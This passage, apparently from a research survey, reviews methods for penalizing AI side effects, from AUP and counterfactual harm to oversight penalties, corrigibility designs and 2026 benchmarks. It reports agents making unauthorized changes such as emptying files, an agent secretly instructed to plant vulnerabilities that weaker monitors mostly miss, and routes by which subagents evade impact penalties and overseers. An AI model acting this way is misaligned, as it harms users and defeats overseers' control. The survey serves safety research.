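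Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, also start from an unknown future goal, but treat it as the goal the designer had in mind all along. They describe a game between a person who knows the true reward function and an agent that doesn't. At some random step t, the person reveals the whole function, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. They ask how the agent should behave until then.

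The agent knows which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is. Let R̄(s) be the average reward of state s over all of them. Let V̄(s) be the average, over the same functions, of the most the agent could earn from s once it knows which one is true. The best behaviour maximizes the expected value of

R̄(s_0) + γ · R̄(s_1) + … + γ^(t−1) · R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t · V̄(s_t)

So the agent weighs what it can probably earn now against how well it will be able to pursue the true goal later.

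Suppose the agent can gain 1 point by breaking a vase, but there is a 20% chance that the true goal needs the vase, in which case breaking it will lose the agent 30 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, the expected loss is about 5.8 points if the person reveals the goal after 10 steps, so the agent should spare the vase. If the person reveals the goal after 500 steps, the expected loss is only 0.8 points, and the agent should break it.

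If the person has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step, the agent doesn't need to keep track of time. It can treat the problem as an ordinary one with the reward

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues note that the future-task method is roughly the case in which every possible goal is to reach a single state.

They also rewrite this reward so that it resembles a side-effect penalty:

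R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) · [V̄(baseline state) − V̄(s)]

The baseline state is where the world would be if the agent had followed some default policy from the start. The penalty weight λ corresponds to p/(1 − p), so it depends on how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. If the designer expects to do so after about 10 steps, p is 0.1 and λ is 0.11. If the designer expects to do so after about 100 steps, λ is 0.01.

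However, the baseline in this formula doesn't affect which behaviour is best, because the agent can't change the baseline term. Any other default policy would give the same result. An agent that plays this game well would also take the sushi, since the true goal might require it. The game explains why an agent should preserve its options, but not why it should let other people use them up. Turner and colleagues concede that choosing a baseline is still "more of an art than a science".

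They tested the idea on two of the 2019 gridworlds, revealing the true goal at step 10. For each of 1,000 random goals, they compared an AUP agent with an ordinary agent that had pursued only the task reward. In Options, where the side effect is getting a crate stuck in a corner, the AUP agent scored higher for 780 of the goals. In Damage, where the side effect is bumping into a person, it scored higher for only 493, about what chance would give, and the researchers were unsure why. When the true goal included a penalty for the side effect, AUP scored far higher in both worlds, by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When they reversed that goal, so that causing the side effect was good, AUP scored lower, but by only 2 and 20 points.

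The game avoids the problem of when to penalize delayed harm. The result depends on the state of the world when the true goal arrives and what the agent can still do about it. An agent that opens the door and closes it again is as well placed as one that never opened it. If the goal arrives while the door is open and the vase is still whole, the agent can go back and close it if it is near enough. Harm that the agent can no longer prevent counts in full, even if it has not happened yet, because V̄ includes everything that follows under the true goal.

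The same reasoning applies to programs. If an agent writes a program that will delete files next week, the agent does better to keep a way of stopping the program, in case the true goal requires the files. This gives the agent a reason to keep control of what it builds, whereas Armstrong had found that a penalty on gains in ability encourages an agent to build machines it can't command.

The agent has the same reason to keep control of everything else. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that preserves its own power may stop people from correcting it. Their theorems don't cover this risk, because they assume that the agent's actions don't affect when it is corrected.

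## 2021 to 2022: measuring effects on other agents and along causal paths

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all depend on what the agent itself can still do, so they can miss a loss that affects only others. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding the agent for what others can achieve after it finishes.

### Rewarding the agent for how others fare

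The agent receives its ordinary task reward at every step. On the step that ends its task, it also receives

extra reward = γ · λ · Σ P(V) · V(s)

where s is the final state. Each V is a value function, which gives the discounted reward that someone can expect to collect from a state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that this function is the right one. The functions can belong to different people, or they can be different guesses about what one person wants.

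Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) later restated the approach in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, with the example of a robot cook in a student kitchen. If the robot mixes an allergen into the shared ingredients, nobody suffers until an allergic student cooks with them. But the extra reward is lower as soon as the robot finishes, because that student can expect a worse future.

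The 2021 experiments used a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. In one experiment, a second agent arrived after the first had left. With λ = 0, the first agent left with the key. With λ above 0, it returned the key, and at higher values it also brought materials for the second agent.

In another experiment, both agents worked at the same time, and the first received λ times the second agent's reward at each step. The second agent followed fixed rules and lost 100 points if it never got the key.

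| λ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once λ is above 1/90. When λ is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

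A high λ can also make the agent interfere. In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 points if anyone tramples the flowers. The first agent walks round if it gives Alice's losses a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to walk round too. Ignoring Bob's extra steps, the fence is worthwhile once the weight is above 2.5. This is the clingy behaviour from the 2018 dilemma about answering for what other people do.

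One variant gives no credit for improvements by replacing V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. If Alice's prospects at the start already took Bob's walk into account, the agent earns nothing for the fence. But this brings back the starting-state baseline. In the Sushi world, the person has less future reward once the meal is over, so the agent could gain by delaying the meal until its own task ends. The experiments with a single final reward avoid this problem because the others act only after the first agent has finished. The version in which agents act simultaneously avoids it by counting rewards as people receive them.

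### What the agent must know about the others

A plain penalty requires no information about what anyone wants, but this method requires the designer to supply value functions, or reward functions if everyone acts at once, and to put different people's rewards on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning the functions from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not try this. The agent can also put off a low final reward by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if there is no discounting, every step is penalized and it has some reliable way to finish.

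The value functions also have to reflect what people will actually do. If V is calculated as though the owner of the files acts as well as possible, it hardly falls when the agent writes the file-deleting program, just as AUP's Q-values hardly fall. V falls by the full loss, apart from discounting, if the calculation accounts for the owner not knowing about the program.

Alamdari and colleagues don't discuss subagents, but their formula can be applied to a harmful one. If the designer lists only people's value functions, the subagent's damage counts through the people it hurts, and its own success doesn't count. Armstrong's way around AUP doesn't work here because the extra reward doesn't depend on the agent's own abilities. The designer has to specify who the people are but doesn't have to define a subagent.

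An open list is less safe because the general version is meant to work without knowing which agents exist, and a subagent that moves about pursuing a goal looks like one more agent with interests. If ten people share the probability equally and the agent adds 90 subagents with equal weight, the people's combined weight falls to 10%. The agent could raise its reward by building many subagents that are easy to please.

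*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to planning and defined side effects by what a plan does to other agents' ability to act. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended it to beliefs by adapting an existing method to avoid some effects on what others know or believe. Such effects can cause harm indirectly, since a person may later act on a false belief.

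### Removing the reason to act through someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent so that it gets no credit for using its effects on other people to reach its goal. The training doesn't penalize or reward the effects themselves.

They start from a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For a system that recommends articles, one arrow runs from the recommendation to the user's clicks, which are the reward. Another path runs from the recommendation to the user's preferences, then to later clicks. The system has an incentive to control the preferences because they lie on a path from its action to its reward.

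Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to abuse, as political beliefs are. Training then works like this:

1. The designer chooses a default action and predicts how the delicate part would develop if the agent took it.
2. For each action it considers, the agent calculates the reward it would get if the delicate part developed as predicted, whatever the agent did.
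3. The agent learns to maximize this calculated reward instead of the real one.

The agent maximizes U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is how the delicate part changes over time after action a, and ā is the default action. A simpler version holds the delicate part fixed in its present state.

In their worked example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10 points. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the points are calculated as if the person were still on the path even after the agent has barged them, so the short way earns nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the next calculation starts from their new position, and the agent takes the short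 way.

A penalty would instead subtract points for pushing the person. With a penalty of 5 points, the agent would still push them, since 10 − 5 is more than 1. The path-specific agent wouldn't push them for any reward. But suppose the person is standing beside the short path, and an agent running past would knock them in. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the bank, so running earns the full 10 points and the agent runs. Any penalty above 9 points for knocking them in would have stopped it.

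The method therefore prevents harm only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't meant to change it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Some drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

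Delay doesn't weaken the method, because the method replaces the delicate part's whole future course. It could even remove the incentive to build subagents. If the designer treated the robot parts in Armstrong's gridworld as delicate, in the calculation they would stay on the floor, and the agent would get no credit for anything the assembled robot did. But the agent would get no credit for useful machines either, and the designer would have to mark everything that could become a subagent. Once a harmful program was running, the agent would have no reason to stop it for the sake of the delicate part.

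Beyond what a plain penalty requires, the designer needs a causal diagram, a decision about what is delicate and a default to predict from. Experiments alone can't reveal the necessary effects over more than one step, so the designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, return to subtracting a penalty, but count only what makes a particular person worse off:

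total reward = U(actual outcome) − λ · h

h = expected value of max(U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome), 0)

U is the person's utility, a number representing how well off they are. The default outcome is what would have happened to the same person in the same circumstances if the agent had taken a default action.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% survive here too. The penalty in Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 paper would be the same for both, since each raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8. But treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients who would have recovered without it. In this example they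 make up 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of all patients, so the expected total reward is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2.

Calculating this requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and hidden chance factors. We infer the hidden factors from what happened, keep them fixed, then switch to the default action and recalculate. In the Sushi world, this would give the same comparison that Krakovna got by fixing the simulator's random seed.

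Without such a model, a designer can only calculate bounds on the harm. The share of patients harmed can't exceed the share who would survive untreated or the share who die when treated. This gives an upper limit of 20% for both treatments, so the limit doesn't distinguish between them.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a published model of the drug aripiprazole. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit.

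### When someone else makes the choice

Suppose an agent threatens a visitor until the visitor breaks a vase worth 1 point to its owner. If the agent had taken the default action of saying nothing, the vase would have survived, so the harm is 1.

The path-specific version of the definition instead holds the visitor's behaviour fixed, as in the 2018 attempt to prevent clinginess, and the harm is 0.

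The effect reverses when a second cause would have produced the same harm. In an example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. If we let Eve react, Bob loses the clubs either way, so Alice's harm is 0. If we assume Eve does nothing, as actually happened, Bob keeps the clubs in the comparison and Alice's harm is 1.

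| | Others react in the comparison | Others do what they really did |
|---|---|---|
| A threatened visitor breaks the vase | 1 | 0 |
| Alice steals what Eve would have stolen | 0 | 1 |

The same method works for the driving agent that spills coffee when doing nothing would cause a crash. If we hold fixed that the car didn't crash, the seats stay clean in the comparison scenario, so the spill counts as a side effect.

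Richens and colleagues accept that neither column is right for every case and leave the choice to whoever asks the question. This is awkward for a penalty that has to work without supervision. It also brings back the problem of distinguishing people from programs, since holding the file-deleting program's behaviour fixed would excuse the agent for writing that program.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this choice. By their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

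1. The person ends up below a default level of utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test the second condition, they may hold any set of other variables at their actual values. One comparison that gives a better outcome is enough, so both the threat and the theft count as harm.

Richens and colleagues reply that this finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. The objection seems right for deciding what to penalize, since neither choice would have saved the soldier.

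The two groups also disagree about defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor's action counts as zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that comparing with no treatment gives the expected result. Using a default level of utility instead of a default action avoids this problem, but someone still has to set the level.

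Whether an action counts as "strict" harm also depends on the available alternatives. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that swerves into a fence, injuring Bob slightly, because it would otherwise hit a stationary car and injure him badly. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. If it could also have alerted Bob, and he would have steered clear, it did strictly harm him. A penalty on strict harm would therefore penalize the car for swerving only if the model included a safer option, whereas AUP's penalty on all changes can penalize it even without one.

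*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, extends their definition to measure the amount of harm. Richens and colleagues object that comparing with the best alternative counts even treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients who die would have lived with treatment 2. In their model, these patients are 16% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). Searching every alternative and every set of fixed variables also quickly becomes impractical, though Beckers and colleagues expect the models used in practice to be small.

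Either definition can handle delay if the outcome includes what happens later. For the file-deleting program, the outcome could be whether the folder exists next month. If the default is not writing the program, the folder's loss counts when the agent writes the program, as long as the comparison doesn't hold the program's behaviour fixed.

For agents that act repeatedly, however, Richens and colleagues suggest a penalty that compares only the next reward after the agent's action with that after the default action. This amounts to a stepwise baseline without a rollout, so it doesn't count the vase breaking later at the end of the conveyor belt. Comparing the person's whole expected future at each step would count the breakage, but the causal model would then have to cover that future too.

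## 2020 to 2026: larger simulated worlds and language-model agents

Delayed harm was rare in the early experiments because the gridworlds were tiny and most effects appeared immediately. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger world in which a small disturbance can keep spreading after the agent has left.

SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three. The agent moves around the grid and can create or remove cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a marked area and 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the test is whether it leaves them alone. Cells next to the agent can't come to life or die on their own,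 so it can disturb a moving pattern just by walking past.

### Letting the world run on

The score uses an inaction baseline, but it compares long stretches of time instead of single moments. When the agent finishes, the simulator runs the world for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds a green cell. It makes the same record, over the same 1,000 steps, for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted. The score measures how much rearranging it takes to turn one record into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, while adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

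Suppose the agent damages a block of four green cells, and the block dies 100 steps after the agent stops. Each of the four squares is then green for 10% of the time instead of 100%, so the score is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The score would have been 4 if the block had died immediately, and 0.4 if it had lasted 900 steps. Later harm therefore counts for less under this score too, but its weight falls much more slowly than under discounting. At γ = 0.97, which Wainwright and Eckersley used in training, harm 100 steps away keeps 5% of its weight.

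Averaging over 1,000 steps also reduces the effect of randomness. Some boards contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random, so two runs of the same board never match at any given moment, but their averages are nearly the same. Without an agent, the averages differ by only about 10% of the usual number of random cells. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. Averaging works here because patterns on a small board soon settle down or keep churning in much the same way. It would work less well in a world where one chance event, such as a close election, can change everything that follows.

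One set of levels tests whether an agent can distinguish short-term from long-term effects. To reach the exit, the agent must cross either a green oscillating pattern or a yellow random one. Both crossings do similar damage at first, but only the yellow pattern grows back. A penalty based only on how the next state looks doesn't distinguish between the two crossings.

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents on the task reward alone. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, then levelled off. Adding a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped somewhat on boards where nothing moved on its own, but on boards with spawners it gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners. The starting-state baseline had caused the same kind of interference in the Sushi world. On the levels with two crossings, even a mild penalty almost stopped agents from finding the exit,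 and it made them no safer.

### AUP with one auxiliary goal

In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. The 2019 version of AUP had given every state a random reward, which is impractical in a world with billions of states. They replaced this with three stages of training:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps. From what it sees, a neural network learns to compress each view of the board into a single number, which becomes the only auxiliary reward.
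2. For the next million steps, a second network learns Q-values for that reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learns the task with a penalty on |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty compares each action with a single no-op and uses no rollout. The table compares the trained agents with agents that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
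|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

A simple starting-state penalty did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks. In the fourth, which has spawners, it usually left the agent with no reward.

Turner and colleagues follow SafeLife's scoring but describe it as comparing the green cells at the end of the episode, without the extra 1,000 steps. As described, the score includes damage that spreads during the episode but not what happens afterwards. In the third task, the AUP agent's episodes averaged about 780 steps, which left time for damage to spread.

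So a one-step penalty reduced a score that includes later effects, although the same kind of penalty misses a vase on a conveyor belt. A result in the paper's appendix helps to explain the difference. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of any auxiliary goal can then differ between the two states by at most

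(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose no more than k steps of reward. With γ = 0.97 and k = 2, the limit is 1.97, while the values themselves can be as high as 33. This limit keeps the penalty small for the vase on the belt, which the agent could take off again within a step or two.

A green pattern is usually much harder to restore once it starts to collapse. The agent's options change as soon as it disturbs the pattern, so a one-step comparison can detect the loss before the damage finishes spreading. This is probably why AUP did well here. The results provide good evidence about harm that spreads from an irreversible first step, but little evidence about harm that the agent could still prevent when it walks away.

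The method was also sensitive to its settings. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more boards, and an agent with λ well above 0.5 stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had helped in the small gridworlds. They warn that the auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from the agent.

In principle, SafeLife could test Armstrong's subagent argument. The Game of Life allows patterns that travel across the board and "guns" that emit an endless stream of them, so a clever enough agent could build a machine and leave it running.

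### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

A designer can't easily calculate Q-values for an agent that runs on a language model. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace them with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other program that rates an action. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default such as asking a person to decide. If q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, then

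Penalty(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, default)|

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. As in AUP, the penalty counts differences in both directions. An action that the overseers rate as safer than the default incurs the same penalty as one that they rate as equally more dangerous.

The main novelty is that λ changes during use. The designer chooses a target rate α for bad outcomes and a step size η. After each action, the agent learns its loss, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (bad), and updates the penalty weight:

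new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one bad outcome, and λ stays level when 5% of outcomes are bad. This removes the need to guess λ in advance, which had been a problem since the first of these penalties.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

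α + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1) / n

where λ_max is the value at which the agent always takes the default. If λ_max is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/n, or 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It assumes that the default never causes a loss, that every other action incurs some penalty, and that the agent learns the loss after each action.

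The guarantee depends more on feedback than on good overseers. If the overseers barely notice the difference between a dangerous action and the default, λ keeps rising after each failure until the agent chooses the default. This lowers the rate of bad outcomes, but the agent also does less useful work.

### What the overseers contributed

The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues with tests that check solutions. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The quickest was the default. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each read the patches and a random sample of four files.

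| Rule | Vulnerable patches | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but an agent could have done almost as well by choosing between patches at random. If it used the thorough patch for a random 9% of issues and the default patch for the rest, 5% of its patches would be vulnerable on average, and it would solve about 13.5% of the issues, only two or three fewer out of 300 than with the overseers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can control how often harm occurs, but it gives little evidence that the overseers could tell which patches were harmful.

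The overseers seem to have been more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which the player faces ethical choices. In one game, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the reward fell only from 54 to 49. At the same violation rate, a random mixture of the default and the unrestricted agent would have earned about 45.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed λ, the agent waited for up to 33 steps at a time in winter, although there was little to harm. With an adjustable λ, it waited for at most 12 steps and visited nearly twice as many squares. The two versions caused harm at about the same rate over the whole experiment, but the adjustable one earned 70 points and the fixed one 62.

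### Would they flag harm that comes later?

Language-model overseers have one advantage over auxiliary values, because they can read code and may recognize a delayed effect without a rollout. If an agent writes a program that will delete a folder next week, an overseer may see this in the code and score the action very differently from the default. The hidden vulnerabilities were also a delayed harm, since they do nothing until an attacker finds them. The coin-toss comparison suggests that the overseers rarely recognized them, though each saw only a small part of the code.

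If the overseers miss the danger, the method has to rely on feedback. Feedback was immediate in the experiment because the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged, but in practice the software's owner would learn of the loss only after an attack. Overman and Bayati extend their guarantee to losses that arrive up to D steps late, which adds D/n to the bound. If an agent acts once a second and the harm appears after a week, D is about 600,000, and the extra term takes about ten weeks to fall to 0.1. Someone also has to trace the loss back to the action that caused it. Otherwise, the action counts as harmless and λ goes down.

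Subagents are harder to handle because the comparison works like a stepwise inaction baseline, with the default in place of the no-op. An agent that has built a subagent can therefore choose the default forever without a penalty. If the subagent then causes harm, the default is no longer harmless, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Raising λ can't help, because the agent is already taking the most cautious action available.

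The overseers' best chance is therefore when the agent builds the subagent. They may do better than AUP here, because Armstrong's construction works by keeping the agent's own abilities constant, and the overseers' scores needn't depend on those abilities. To get past the overseers, the subagent would have to look harmless to whoever reads its code. But Overman and Bayati caution that a method that controls a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

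### Low impact in a strict ranking of goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses AUP as one part of a larger design. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A well-known list of criteria for this, from 2015, includes the requirement that any subagents the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. Nayebi's agent has five goals, in order of priority:

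1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Keep the AUP penalty low.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five goals, with weights w₁ to w₅ far enough apart that a gain on the task can't make up for a failure on a safety goal. Suppose the task reward ranges from −1 to 1, its weight w₅ is 1, and the designer wants to rule out any impact of 0.1 or more. Then the weight on impact, w₄, must be above 20. This is like an ordinary side-effect penalty with λ above 20.

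Such a penalty works like the hard rule that Krakovna and colleagues rejected because it would forbid making an omelette. In a 2026 revision, Nayebi suggests ignoring impacts below some threshold. This would allow small side effects but still forbid large ones that the task requires.

The AUP penalty here is based on beliefs, because the agent can't see the full state of the world. Let b₀ be the probabilities it would assign to possible states after one step of doing nothing, and b′ the probabilities after its action. With k auxiliary utilities u₁ to u_k, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

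(1/k) · Σ |expected u_i under b₀ − expected u_i under b′|

For example, suppose one utility is 1 if a vase is whole and 0 if it is broken, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the vase being inside a certain box. If the agent crushes the box, the expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5, so this utility contributes 0.5 to the sum.

The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper define inaction differently. In the 2025 version, the no-op froze the whole world, so a conveyor belt's movement could count as an effect of the agent. In the 2026 version, the world keeps changing during a no-op, which makes the comparison a true stepwise inaction baseline. Both versions compare outcomes only one step ahead, so they miss the vase on the belt unless the designer chooses utilities that predict what comes next. One utility in the 2026 version does this by measuring whether anything could switch the agent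 off within a given number of steps, but Nayebi sets that number to one.

### A theorem about agents that create agents

Nayebi's main theorem covers an agent that acts for T rounds and can "spawn" other agents, meaning that it can start a new process with its own instructions. The agent may have learned its goals imperfectly and may plan imperfectly. The theorem limits the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. That chance is at most the size of its errors, times a constant that depends on the weights, times

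1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

At γ = 0.99, this sum is about 170 for T = 100 rounds and over 2 million for T = 1,000, so the guarantee becomes much weaker over the long periods in which delayed harm appears.

The theorem's own conditions rule out γ = 0.99 in any case. They require each safety margin to be larger than 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with w₅ multiplied by the largest possible task utility. The margin for low impact is always smaller than w₄. Because of the ranking, w₂ and w₃ are larger than w₄, and w₁ is more than 1.5 times w₄, so W is more than 4.5 times w₄. The condition therefore requires

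w₄ > 9 · w₄ · γ/(1 − γ)

which is true only if γ is below 0.1. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away less than 1% of its full weight. The sum then exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are extremely small. An agent that plans so little ahead is also a poor model of one that could cause trouble next week.

The theorem assumes that spawned agents are safe. Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new agent inherits its parent's five goals. This rule is sensible when designers control how copies start, but it doesn't address Armstrong's example, in which an agent builds a robot from spare parts and programs it however it chooses. An agent in Nayebi's model could do the same through ordinary actions such as moving and writing, which the rule doesn't cover. The AUP penalty would then have to detect the subagent with a one-step comparison,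 and Armstrong had shown how a subagent could evade such a comparison.

The first goal offers better protection because the agent has to ask a person before it builds anything, but this protection depends on the person's ability to recognize a dangerous subagent. Inherited goals also do not solve the earlier problem of two AIs that back each other up and each count their own impact as nearly zero.

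Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic if and only if some other program finishes running. Deciding whether every such agent will misbehave would solve the halting problem, which is impossible in general. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a check that covers the next hour will miss harm from a program set to run next week.

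Nayebi calls the design the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a standard model of an agent that a person can switch off. However, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already described agents that met all five of the 2015 criteria, including the one about subagents. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggested ways to estimate each goal in a language model, such as measuring the AUP penalty from the model's internal representations. In the 2026 version, Nayebi states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current models.

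### How often current agents cause side effects

Overman and Bayati apply their penalty only when a trained model chooses between actions, and Nayebi's work is purely theoretical, so neither project shows a developer training a language model with a penalty relative to a baseline. But evidence is growing about how often current agents cause side effects without such a penalty.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that complete a harmless request but do damage on the way. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. The agent prevents the text from being added twice by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change.

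To find such cases, one model made small changes to ordinary coding tasks and wrote a hidden test for a particular harm. The researchers kept a task if an agent completed it and caused the harm. From the resulting 1,046 candidates, they selected the 150 that other models rated most valid. They then tested four stronger agents that had not been used in the selection. These agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but completed only 37.0% without causing the harm. The share of tasks completed with the harm ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

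These figures show that stronger models make many of the same mistakes as weaker ones, and that a test of task success alone would miss nearly all of these failures. They don't measure how often agents cause damage in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks on which weaker agents had already made such mistakes.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on a more ordinary mix of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, though it also set traps. It compared every change the agent made with a list of permitted changes. Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

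Many of these failures came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward an email, two emails fit the description, and the agent picks one instead of asking. Agents made an unauthorized change in 38.8% of tasks with ambiguous requests. When the request was clear, they made one in 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

The two benchmarks treat late and indirect harm differently:

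- Chen and colleagues inspect the files after the agent has finished. Damage done by a script or another agent counts if it has happened by then, because the test doesn't depend on who did it. A program that will delete a folder next week would pass unless the test looks for the program itself.
- *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks permission at the moment of each change, so it can count an unauthorized act long before any harm follows. It doesn't count harm that follows from a permitted act.

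The second benchmark includes "cascade" tasks, in which a change can spread to other people. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent also sends new invitations to partners outside the company. Agents made unauthorized changes in 6.5% of the cascade tasks. This figure covers the invitations but not what the partners do after receiving them.

Research on agents that operate a computer through its screen also focuses more on the action itself than on its later results. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), for example, defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe action that goes against what the user wanted and arises from an ordinary request or setting.

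Definitions used for reporting accidents are broader. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes an OECD definition that covers any event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. A folder that disappears a week after the agent has finished would count if the loss is serious enough, but investigators would still have to connect the loss to the agent. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually lack the information needed for this, such as the agent's reasoning. They recommend that companies keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. For the deleted folder, the useful log entry would be the one from a week earlier, when the agent wrote the program.
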